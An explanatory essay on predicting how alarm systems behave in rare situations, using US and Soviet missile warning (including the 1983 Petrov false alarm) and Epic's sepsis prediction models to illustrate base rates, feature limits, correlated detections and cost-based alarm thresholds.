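# Predicting machine behaviour in rare alarm situations from training data and feature choices

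## What an alarm system does and why rare cases matter

An alarm system uses sensor readings to decide whether to warn, act or stay silent. Examples include earthquake warning networks, collision-avoidance software in cars, bedside monitors in hospitals and missile-warning satellites. The event that justifies building one hardly ever happens. A missile-warning crew may serve for decades without an attack on its own country, and a car's automatic emergency braking may go unused for years. There are therefore few or no records of how the system behaves in the real event. Predicting what it will do requires indirect evidence: what it senses, which errors its developers most wanted to avoid, which examples it learned from, and how it performs in tests that simulate the event.

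Missile warning is a useful first example because the event it is meant to detect is about as rare and as harmful as any, and because the US government has published a fair amount about how its system works.

### From sensor to action

The US Space Force detects launches with the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), a group of satellites whose sensors pick up the heat of burning rocket motors. In C4ISRNET's *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021), the squadron commander Brandon Davenport calls it "a passive collector" of infrared photons. The data it collects is interpreted on the ground.

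Software links successive detections into a track, the path of one apparent object. It then computes features of the track, such as speed or altitude. A decision rule combines these features into a score, a single number that rises as the track looks more like a launch. The system raises an alarm only if the score is above a threshold.

Alarm systems differ in what happens after the alarm. A car's emergency brake acts by itself. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*, on the Iranian attacks on Israel in 2024, describes the steps at a US missile-warning station. A tone sounds, and a crew member checks the object's trajectory and flight profile while a second experienced operator confirms the reading. The crew then notifies the Combined Space Operations Center, which works out which sites, ships and people are in the danger area. All of this has to happen while the missile is in flight.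 When Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq in January 2020, they were in the air for about six minutes, and the troops needed some of that time to reach their bunkers.

An alarm system can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an alarm with no threat behind it, and a miss is a real threat for which the system raises no alarm. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated a series of false alerts from missile-warning systems for the Senate Armed Services Committee. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch without swamping the crews with irrelevant detections, a balance that *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) called "a continuing problem". A later section explains where developers put the threshold and why.

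### Rules, classifiers and language models

Developers can build the decision rule in several ways, and their choices enter each at a different point.

People who write alarm rules by hand state the conditions explicitly. Until June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US nuclear bombers, had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews at any indication of a missile attack. After two false alerts that month, new instructions required him, under most conditions, to compare the data arriving straight from the sensors with the data relayed by NORAD, the North American air defence command. Anyone who reads either version can tell what it prescribes for a given input, including one that has never occurred. But in situations that its writers did not imagine, a rule may prescribe something absurd or nothing at all.

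A trained classifier gets its decision rule from training data, which are recorded or simulated examples, each with a label such as "launch" or "no launch". Developers choose the features, examples and labels, and set how heavily training penalises false alarms and misses. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels well. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and in a large classifier nobody can read it directly from those numbers. Since the rule depends on the examples, they may need updating. John Stengel of the defence company Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET in 2024 that when a country modifies a weapon or fields a new one, his team has to add it to the training scenarios for the company's missile-track software.

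A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to give answers that people rate highly. In an alarm system, it would probably advise a person by taking a description of the situation and writing a recommendation. Developers influence that recommendation through their choice of training text, the later training, and the instructions that precede each question. The system may have no explicit threshold. The model can give different advice when the same sensor data is described differently, and the person reading the advice may not follow it, so a forecast of the outcome has to cover both the model's advice and the person's response.

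### Base rates and Bayes' rule

The base rate is how often real threats occur among all the signals that the system examines. When it is very low, most alarms are false even if the detector is good. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation. For any reading, which may be a single measurement or the fact that a track passed a filter,

P(threat | reading) = P(reading | threat) × P(threat) ÷ [P(reading | threat) × P(threat) + P(reading | no threat) × P(no threat)]

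where P(threat) is the base rate and the vertical bar means "given". The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of a real threat after the reading equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reading is if the threat is real than if it is not.

Space Force personnel use satellites to track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one, according to Sodders (2023) in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an article from the service's procurement command. Reim gives the same ratio in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, published in the trade journal Aviation Week. At that ratio, an event picked at random has a 1 in 1,201 chance of being real, or about 0.08%.

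Northrop Grumman developed a machine-learning filter to thin out these tracks using dozens of features, including motion, speed and altitude. Sodders reports that in a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, the filter cut false tracks by 80% and discarded no real events. At those rates, a real track passes with probability 1 and a false track with probability 0.2, so the likelihood ratio for a track that passes is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. The odds that a track is real rise from 1:1,200 to 1:240, or from a chance of about 0.08% to about 0.4%. The crew's workload falls by four fifths, but nearly every track it still sees is false. For even odds, the filter would have to remove more than 99.9% of false tracks and still lose no real ones.

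That 0.4% figure is a poor guide to safety. If the filter wrongly discarded one real launch in ten, the chance that a remaining track is real would fall from 0.41% to 0.37%, a change no operator could notice from the screen. The case for the filter depends almost entirely on the claim that it lost no real events, and the public evidence for that claim is limited. The figures come from the filter's maker and from the Space Force team that proposed the project and won $3 million for it. Sodders does not give the number of real tracks in the study. At the operational ratio, 100,000 tracks would contain only about 83 real ones.

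The consequences of a wrong score also depend on what happens to a track that the filter marks as doubtful. Sodders describes a tool that reduces the false events presented to operators. Stengel told C4ISRNET that the software would flag a track as probably not a missile but still show it to a person, who would decide. If the filter wrongly flags a real missile, the operator loses time under Stengel's description, but would miss the missile if the software kept the track off the screen.

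The official counts also don't fit together well. At 1,200 to 1, about 6,500 events a month imply about 65 real ones a year, but Davenport said his crews detected about 1,000 missiles in 2020. The two figures may cover different things. A salvo may count as a single event in one of them, or the monthly total may leave out tracks that earlier software has already removed. The base rate of 0.08% is best read as an order of magnitude.

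### From a false track to an alarm

A false track falls well short of an alarm to commanders. Hart and Goldwater counted the formal conferences that the US command posts held at each level of seriousness from January 1979 through June 1980.

| Conference | What it was for | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Events other than threatening or ambiguous launches, including changes to the sensors | 3,703 |
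| Missile display, possible threat | Detections that might threaten North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Brings in senior officials such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | Brings in all senior personnel, including the President | 0 |

By October 1980, no missile attack conference had taken place. Each level is another filter with its own threshold, and people operate most of the filters.

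Each level also involves a different question, with its own base rate. The answer to "Is this a missile?" was yes about a thousand times in 2020. The answer to "Is it aimed at Americans?" was yes far less often, and the January 2020 attack was the only such case Davenport could recall since about 2003. There has never been a nuclear attack on North America. An excellent record of identifying missiles is therefore very little evidence of how well a system would identify a nuclear attack.

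### Three kinds of rare case

Different kinds of rare case call for different responses. The system should raise the alarm for a real threat, but not for a look-alike event, which is harmless but produces readings that resemble those of a real threat, as in the Soviet false alarm of 1983. A rare case can also be a combination of individually familiar readings that have not occurred together before.

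None of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980 involved a real attack. In October 1979, a radar picked up a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false launch and impact report. The rocket body was a clear look-alike. The following month, someone inadvertently fed simulated data into NORAD's computers, and the displays showed a mass raid. The simulated data were also a look-alike, and a very close one, because such data are designed to resemble an attack.

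The March 1980 conference was different. Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told the President's national security adviser that launches from there were "not unusual". But one missile's direction was alarming because its "fan", the area that its track appeared to threaten, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

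On 3 June 1980 the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes the command posts concluded that the data were false, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical sequence and different posts were receiving different figures. People did well here, and *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization*, which describes a research system for infrared satellite data, says that trained operators are especially good at recognising unique situations. Hart and Goldwater were less comfortable. They asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that arrived just after a burst of stray data, a combination that would have been unfamiliar to them.

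Developers can prepare for some of these three kinds of rare case better than others. They can simulate a real threat, and they can add a look-alike to the training data once they have seen it. Unfamiliar combinations of features are too numerous to list. Ten features with ten distinguishable levels each give ten billion combinations, and a system will encounter only a small fraction of them before a rare alarm situation occurs.

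### One decision and a failure rate

A prediction about an alarm system may concern what the system will do with a particular input, or its failure rate, measured as the share of cases it gets wrong or the number of failures per unit of use. Evidence for one kind of prediction can be nearly useless for the other.

The events of June 1980 show the difference between knowing how often a system fails and knowing how it will fail. NORAD spokesmen estimated that a computer or a piece of communications equipment transmitted false information two or three times a year, though nobody had kept records. From that rate, a planner could expect a few such incidents a year but could not predict that a faulty chip would begin randomly writing the digit 2 in place of zeros in the part of a message that reported the number of incoming missiles. When NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration three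 days later, the error recurred. Engineers could now reproduce this failure almost at will, but they had learned almost nothing about how often other kinds of failure would occur.

Running a fixed program on a known input is enough to predict its decision, but nobody has the input in advance. Language models are also harder to predict because they commonly choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers.

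A failure rate should be stated with the set of cases it covers, because the choice of cases can hide the failures that matter. A filter that discarded every satellite track would be right 1,200 times out of 1,201. Its failure rate would be below 0.1% over all tracks but 100% over real launches.

### AI in nuclear warning in 2026

US warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional missiles, as Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer note in a June 2025 paper for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Machine learning adopted for conventional missile warning therefore becomes part of nuclear warning too.

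It has probably done so already. In September 2025 the Space Force accepted for operational use FORGE, a new ground system that processes data from the current satellites and will process data from their successors. Its developer, SciTec (2025), says that it has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and that this makes the system more sensitive. Space Operations Command confirmed the acceptance and praised the software's speed and accuracy in its announcement, but did not mention AI. There is no public information on which steps between sensor and alarm now depend on a trained classifier. The Space Force has also retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, a series that began in 1970 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*).

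The status of the Northrop Grumman filter is less clear. The Space Force expected to accept it by early 2025, but there is no public confirmation that it did. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), published in November, describes it only as software that was in development in 2024. It adds that US early-warning systems are semi-automated and that human operators interpret what they report. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), a Space Force profile of a missile-warning officer, also describes people analysing the tracks and reporting to commanders.

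The Pentagon wants more automation. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) invited bids for AI software that would merge satellite, radar and video data with classified intelligence reports and display the result within five seconds, preferably two. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* calls for alerts with confidence scores, which may go to an analyst who decides, to a person who supervises, or into "automated workflows". The stated reason is that existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart and to keep threat models current (also quoted in Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*).

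None of this gives a machine authority over nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that at the Pentagon, AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, and by SIPRI's count, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly made such a commitment. These commitments cover the decision to use the weapons, but they leave open how much a trained system may filter warnings before they reach the decision-makers.

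## Sensors and features: what the system can tell apart

A decision rule receives only the features that its developers chose to compute. If two situations produce the same features, a deterministic system (one with no random step) gives the same answer in both. More training doesn't help, because training changes only which answer goes with which features. If one situation is a missile launch and the other is sunlight on a cloud, the system will be wrong about one of them.

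### The smallest possible error

A short calculation gives the share of errors that no decision rule can avoid. Let x stand for one possible set of feature values. Some fraction of all cases are real threats that produce x, and some fraction are harmless events that produce x. A rule that raises the alarm at x is wrong about all the harmless cases there, and a rule that stays silent is wrong about all the threats. The better choice still leaves the smaller of the two fractions, so

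minimum error = sum over all x of the smaller of P(threat and x) and P(no threat and x)

Statisticians call this the Bayes error. Deciding by coin toss at x does not lower it, since the expected error then falls between the two fractions. The same reasoning holds if developers consider a miss worse than a false alarm and weight each fraction by how serious the error it represents is before taking the smaller one.

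Suppose a system examines a million events, of which ten are real threats, and four of those threats produce the same reading as 60 harmless events. The developers can accept either 60 false alarms or four misses. They then add a sensor that distinguishes 57 of the 60 harmless events from the threats. An alarm on the reading that the four threats still share with three harmless events now catches all four threats and raises only three false alarms. The minimum number of errors falls only from four to three, but the developers no longer have to choose between missing four threats and raising 60 false alarms.

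An extra feature never raises the minimum achievable error, because a rule can ignore it. A trained system may still do worse with the feature if the training data contain too few examples to show what it means. A sensor usually records far more than the features retain, so two events that look different in the raw images may become identical once software has reduced each one to a position, a brightness and a time. Better software can separate these events, but only another sensor can separate events whose raw readings are identical.

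For rare threats, nobody can compute the minimum error with any confidence, because the formula requires knowing how often threats and harmless events produce each reading. Developers can instead look for harmless events that would produce the same features as a real threat. The designers of the first Soviet early-warning satellites dealt with the most common such event, sunlight reflected from the ground and clouds, but their solution left the system vulnerable to a rarer one.

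### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

The Oko satellites carried infrared and visible-light sensors that could detect a burning rocket motor against black space but not against the Earth's surface, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002). They therefore observed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that a rising missile appeared against space, beyond the edge of the planet. Sensor technology was only one reason for this geometry. The system had to detect only land-based missiles launched from US territory. A satellite in a fixed position looking down on the United States would also have been out of contact with ground stations on Soviet soil, and the early satellites lasted only about two years, which made the more expensive fixed orbit poor value.

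The grazing view also reduced the amount of reflected sunlight reaching the satellite, because light that leaves the ground at such a shallow angle crosses a long stretch of atmosphere, which absorbs much of it. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) call the grazing view a wise choice in *False alarm, nuclear danger*.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker south of Moscow where a crew checked the satellites' warnings. The system had entered combat service only the year before, after years of satellite failures and software trouble. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, over northern Europe. Seen from the satellite, the sun was directly behind Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main US field of intercontinental missiles.

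Forden and his co-authors think that there were scattered high clouds over Malmstrom. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the equinox the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors and sent many times more light towards the sensor. Because the clouds were high, that light also passed through much less of the absorbing atmosphere. The geometry that suppressed the usual background therefore let through a rare and much brighter one. They offer this explanation as a guess that fits their analysis. Podvig's 2002 article mentions a later finding that the software could not properly handle reflections of the sun. The two explanations are compatible, since the clouds would have supplied the light and the software would have classified it as a launch.

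The computer reported one launch, then another, and eventually five, probably as different clouds caught the sun. The designers were proud that computers rather than people made this assessment, and the alarm may have gone up the chain of command automatically. Petrov later remembered getting calls, apparently from the General Staff, asking for more information. He told his superiors that the alarm was false.

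### The algorithm's inputs and Petrov's

The software relied on infrared light over a known missile field, and that light met its criteria for a launch. Petrov also considered the number of launches. He understood that the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, and he decided, as Forden and colleagues put it, that "nobody starts a war with just five missiles". In Bayesian terms, a count of exactly five was much less likely in the kind of attack he imagined than under some unknown fault.

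The software also had the launch count, but a higher count apparently made an alarm more serious, since the system was especially likely to pass an alarm upwards if it involved more than one launch. Petrov thought five launches were too few for a real American attack. He was relying on background knowledge of what such an attack would look like, which the software lacked and no sensor could have supplied.

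His reasoning also could not distinguish some real attacks from a false alarm. The first five missiles of a large salvo would briefly have given the same count, and a small strike on the Soviet leadership might never have given a higher one. If he had been wrong about American strategy, the same argument would have led him to miss a real attack. But his reasoning did fit the purpose of the system, which Podvig notes had to detect a large-scale attack and was not required to detect isolated launches.

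Retellings often add that Petrov had no confirmation from the ground radars, a detail that Forden and colleagues do not mention. The radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which would have given about 15 minutes of warning, compared with about 30 from the satellites. Until then, the radars would have detected nothing whether or not missiles were on their way, so the lack of confirmation had a likelihood ratio of 1. Once the warheads were due above the horizon, a continued lack of detections would have been very strong evidence of a false alarm. Any guess about what an AI would have done in Petrov's place depends on which of these inputs it would have received, and when.

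Petrov believed that the investigators afterwards tried to make him a scapegoat to avoid admitting that the equipment had gone into service too early. The Soviet Union changed the system in 1984, when it began to keep an additional satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic. Forden and colleagues write that the missile fields were then always in view from two very different angles, at least one of them free of reflections. But according to Podvig's later article, the new satellite was of the same type, also limited to a grazing view, and observed launches at the same angle above the horizon as the older ones. The views presumably differed in direction, because the older satellites looked across the Arctic and the new one from above the equator, so a cloud could not reflect the sun into both at once. A satellite that could reportedly detect a launch against the Earth's surface followed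 only in 1991.

### Whether the alarm could have led to a launch

Many people credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig admires what Petrov did but doubts that a war was so close. His 2002 article calls the role of the warning system in Soviet and Russian nuclear operations "rather limited", and he has since argued this in more detail. Soviet planners expected to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. In the 1980s they were working towards a launch while an attack was still under way, but under either plan, he argues, they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching. There were at least three levels of command above the centre that operated the satellites. At most, the General Staff and the political leaders would have issued a preliminary command, which made the forces ready to retaliate. Podvig is certain that someone along the way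 would have recognised the alarm as false.

That last claim is the weakest part of the case because it predicts how frightened people would have behaved in a crisis that never happened. The rest depends on how the Soviet Union had organised its forces, which historians can check. Podvig himself says that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. In 2000 he and his co-authors had called the incident "all but disastrous" and described the arrangements for launch authority at the time as unclear.

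If he is right about the explosions, the main Soviet protection against a false alarm also came from a choice of feature. Clouds can be mistaken for a rocket motor in infrared, but nothing harmless resembles a nuclear explosion on one's own territory. However, a system that relies on that signal can respond only after the first weapons have landed.

### Five detections from one cause

Launches appeared on Petrov's displays one after another. Whether the later detections strengthened the evidence of an attack depends on what else could have caused them.

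Take some invented numbers. Before any detection, the odds of an attack are one to a million, and each detection has a likelihood ratio of 20. After one detection, the odds are 20 to a million, or 1 to 50,000. If all five detections are independent, the ratios multiply:

20 × 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 3,200,000

The odds become 3.2 to 1 in favour of an attack, a probability of 76%. But the ratios can be multiplied only if false detections occur independently of each other. If one cloud field caused all five, the last four would add no information, and the probability of an attack would still be about 1 in 50,000.

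Real cases usually lie between these extremes, and even a small chance of a shared cause makes a large difference. Suppose that a real attack is sure to produce all five detections, that without an attack the chance of the first detection is 1 in 20, and that 1 in 100 of these false detections is caused by a cloud field that also triggers the other four. The chance of five false detections is then about 1/20 × 1/100, or 1 in 2,000, since coincidence among unrelated causes adds less than 1 in 3 million. The combined likelihood ratio is about 2,000 instead of 3.2 million, and the probability of an attack is 0.2% instead of 76%.

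More detections of the same kind would barely change that figure. If the cloud field was as likely to trigger fifty detections as five, the probability would still be 0.2% after fifty. The strength of the evidence from a set of readings is limited by the chance that one harmless cause would produce all of them. For rare events that chance is very hard to estimate, because the shared cause may never have occurred before. An engineer who estimated it from the ordinary false detections of 1982 would have had no reason to include a mirror-like reflection at the equinox.

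### Independent sensor types

A second type of sensor helps because few harmless events affect both types. The Soviet plan of 1972 combined infrared satellites with ground radars partly for this reason. Most of the radars used radio waves between 1.5 and 2 metres long, and a sunlit cloud gives no missile-like echo at that wavelength. A falling rocket body can look like a missile on radar, as one did on an American radar in October 1979, but it has no burning motor for an infrared satellite to detect.

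In the same example, suppose that a radar detection has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and that nothing harmless triggers both the radar and the satellite. The combined ratio is then 2,000 × 1,000, or 2 million, and the probability of an attack rises from 0.2% to 67%, which is higher than fifty more satellite detections could raise it.

Waiting for two sensors to agree would have used up about half of the warning time that the Soviet satellites were meant to provide. Requiring agreement also increases misses, because a threat that either sensor misses raises no alarm. If each sensor independently detects 95% of real threats, both detect only about 90% of them. Some threats are also entirely outside one sensor's coverage. Oko's designers deliberately excluded missiles launched from submarines, so an empty satellite display was no evidence against a submarine attack.

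Sensors that appear independent may also depend on the same part. Oko's designers planned for up to nine satellites with overlapping coverage, partly so that the sun would not blind every satellite in position to detect a launch. Overlapping coverage protects against a bad viewing angle, but not against a flaw in software that processes all the satellites' data. In May 2001, a fire at the control station near Moscow cut off all four satellites then in operation, and the station was out of action for more than three months. In the United States, the false alerts of June 1980 came from a communications device that relayed the warning data.

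Having a second operator confirm a reading on the same display, as American missile-warning crews do, guards against a mistake by the first operator. It protects much less against a false reading, because both operators depend on the same data. Similarly, two classifiers trained on the same simulated launches may both misjudge an event that the simulation left out.

### The Epic sepsis model

Some features in a hospital's data depend on what the staff already suspect. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to a large share of American hospitals, released an alarm system for sepsis in 2018. The system computes a score between 0 and 100 from each patient's record several times an hour, and the hospital sets the score that triggers an alert.

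Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the first version by the time a University of Michigan team tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.63, which means that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 50% and a perfect model 100%. The model raised alerts for 18% of the hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

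Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) calculate in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* that an alert in that test had a likelihood ratio of only 1.94. An alert raised the probability of sepsis from about 7% to 12%. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of sepsis based on billing codes, which he considered imprecise (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

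Another problem was that the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. Patients who receive antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis, so the feature works well on past records. But a doctor who has ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis no longer needs the alarm. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much of the model's accuracy remained without such hints. They took 77,582 stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and discarded every score after a given point in the stay.

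| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. Without the scores that followed these orders, the model did no better than chance, with about 5% of its alerts correct.

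Dependence on the doctors' orders explains only part of the drop. Early in a stay, the record contains less information of every kind, which makes the task harder for any model. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so more than half of the drop in Epic's model might have occurred even without orders among its features.

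An alert that depends on a doctor's orders is also weak evidence that the doctor is right. Suppose a doctor orders antibiotics on a hunch, the order raises the score, and the resulting alert makes the doctor more confident. The doctor has then counted the hunch twice, just as a warning system can count one cloud field as five launches.

### Newer versions of the sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. When the team counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics,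 lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. On this evidence, the new version does far more than repeat what doctors already suspect. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 visits in the Boston area without showing the scores to staff, so the alerts could not influence treatment. Leaving out everything after an order for cultures or antibiotics made little or no difference, but leaving out everything after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 under the definition of sepsis the model was trained on. Some of that drop may be due to a change in which patients were compared, because the model's precision improved in the same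 test, as it would if a larger share of the remaining patients had sepsis. Still, the result gives reason to doubt the paper's statement that there was no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis.

The main definition of sepsis in both evaluations counts a case only if someone ordered a culture and antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody noticed, for whom an independent alarm would be most valuable, are therefore not counted as cases, whether or not the model flagged them.

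The figures also depend on what evaluators count as one prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version, without local adjustment, on 31,951 stays in three hospitals. The AUROC was 0.86 when they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. That method requires the time of onset, which nobody at the bedside knows in advance. When they instead used the score at each hour to predict whether sepsis would follow within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every correct one. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues found higher values, between 0.75 and 0.86, when they evaluated individual scores over similar periods, so local adjustment may account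 for part of the gap.

Patel and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the first version of Epic's sepsis model over eleven sets of results, with individual hospitals between 0.54 and 0.72. Epic replied that the studies in their review largely covered its first-generation models (TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). That is true, but Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using the original sepsis model in August 2025, and 95 using the new one.

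The differences between hospitals are consistent with the identical-features limit. The first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). The second version shows a similar pattern within hospitals. In the Boston study, its AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Most people in an emergency department do not resemble a patient with sepsis, but many intensive care patients without sepsis have the same abnormal readings as those with it, so the features separate the two groups less well there.

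A missing feature can make a model's output unusable. The second version's scores are unreliable during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and Epic advises evaluators to disregard them. Wong and colleagues therefore had to exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% of the sepsis cases in one health system and 30% in another.

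## Error costs, thresholds and suppressed alarms

When real threats and harmless events produce the same reading, developers have to accept either false alarms or misses. They choose between these errors when they set the alarm threshold, and the best threshold depends on how much harm each one does.

### The cost-threshold rule

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, given the reading. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, each measured against what the correct action would have cost. An alarm is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. Silence is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. The alarm is the better choice when

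p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA

Adding p × C_FA to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

raise the alarm if p > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. This might suit an alarm that sends people into a shelter for a few minutes. If a false alarm is 9 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%. This might suit a system that fires at approaching aircraft near a busy air route, where a false alarm could destroy an airliner.

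Suppose both systems compute a probability of 30% from the same reading. For the shelter alarm, silence has an expected cost of 0.3 × 99 = 29.7, compared with 0.7 for an alarm, so the system raises the alarm. For the weapon, an alarm has an expected cost of 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, compared with 0.3 for silence, so the system does nothing. Both follow the rule correctly. The weapon would also do nothing at 80%, which an observer might well call a malfunction. To predict either system's response, a forecaster needs to know the costs as well as the sensors and the evidence.

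The rule and the base rate together determine how strong the evidence must be. An alarm is worth raising if the likelihood ratio of the reading exceeds (C_FA ÷ C_miss) multiplied by the odds against a threat before the reading. With 1,200 false satellite tracks for every real one, the ratio must exceed about 12 if a miss is weighted 99 times as heavily as a false alarm, and 10,800 if a false alarm is weighted 9 times as heavily as a miss. The Northrop Grumman filter's ratio of 5 would not justify an alarm in either case.

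Developers seldom write down how much worse they consider a miss than a false alarm, but every alarm threshold implies a ratio. A hospital that alerts its staff at a 5% probability of sepsis is acting as if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm, even if it chose 5% only to keep the number of alerts manageable. The harm from each error also changes with use. Staff who have answered many false alarms respond more slowly to the next alarm, so a false alarm today raises the chance of a miss later.

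### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the readings assigned a probability of 5% are real threats, and likewise for every other value. Suppose the shelter alarm assigns a probability of 3% to a group of readings of which only 0.3% are real threats. It sounds each time, at an expected cost of 0.997 per reading, whereas staying silent would have an expected cost of 0.003 × 99, or about 0.3. The threshold is correct, but the overestimated probability leads the system to choose the action with the higher expected cost.

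A system with a good AUROC can still miss threats, because AUROC depends only on how the system ranks cases. If a programming error divided every probability by ten, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same. But with an alarm threshold of 1%, the system would no longer raise an alarm for any threat it had previously scored between 1% and 10%. A similar problem occurs when developers train a system on a much higher proportion of threats than occurs in reality and do not correct its probabilities afterwards, as the next section explains.

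Errors in estimated probabilities are harder to detect when the alarm threshold is low. If the threshold lies between 0.3% and 3%, a shelter alarm sounds for a reading with a 3% chance of being a real threat but not for one with a 0.3% chance. Nearly all readings at either probability are harmless, so telling the two probabilities apart takes hundreds of similar cases with known outcomes. Those records do not exist for the rarest threats.

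### Regional and strategic missile warning

A September 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, sets different standards for two kinds of missile warning. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained the instruction under the Freedom of Information Act and published it in July 2026. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, cautions that newer orders may have replaced it, but thinks its main principles still apply.

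Regional warning protects forces abroad from missiles that may arrive within minutes. Commanders there have adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning, in which crews report a launch as fast as possible, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports". Strategic warning informs the President and other leaders about an attack on North America. Under the instruction, these reports must be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous, with "little room for error".

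The cost rule explains much of the difference. A false regional warning sends troops to their bunkers unnecessarily, while a missed attack may kill them. A false strategic warning could contribute to a nuclear launch, but missing a real nuclear attack would also be catastrophic. It is unclear how to apply the rule when both costs are enormous and nobody can estimate their ratio.

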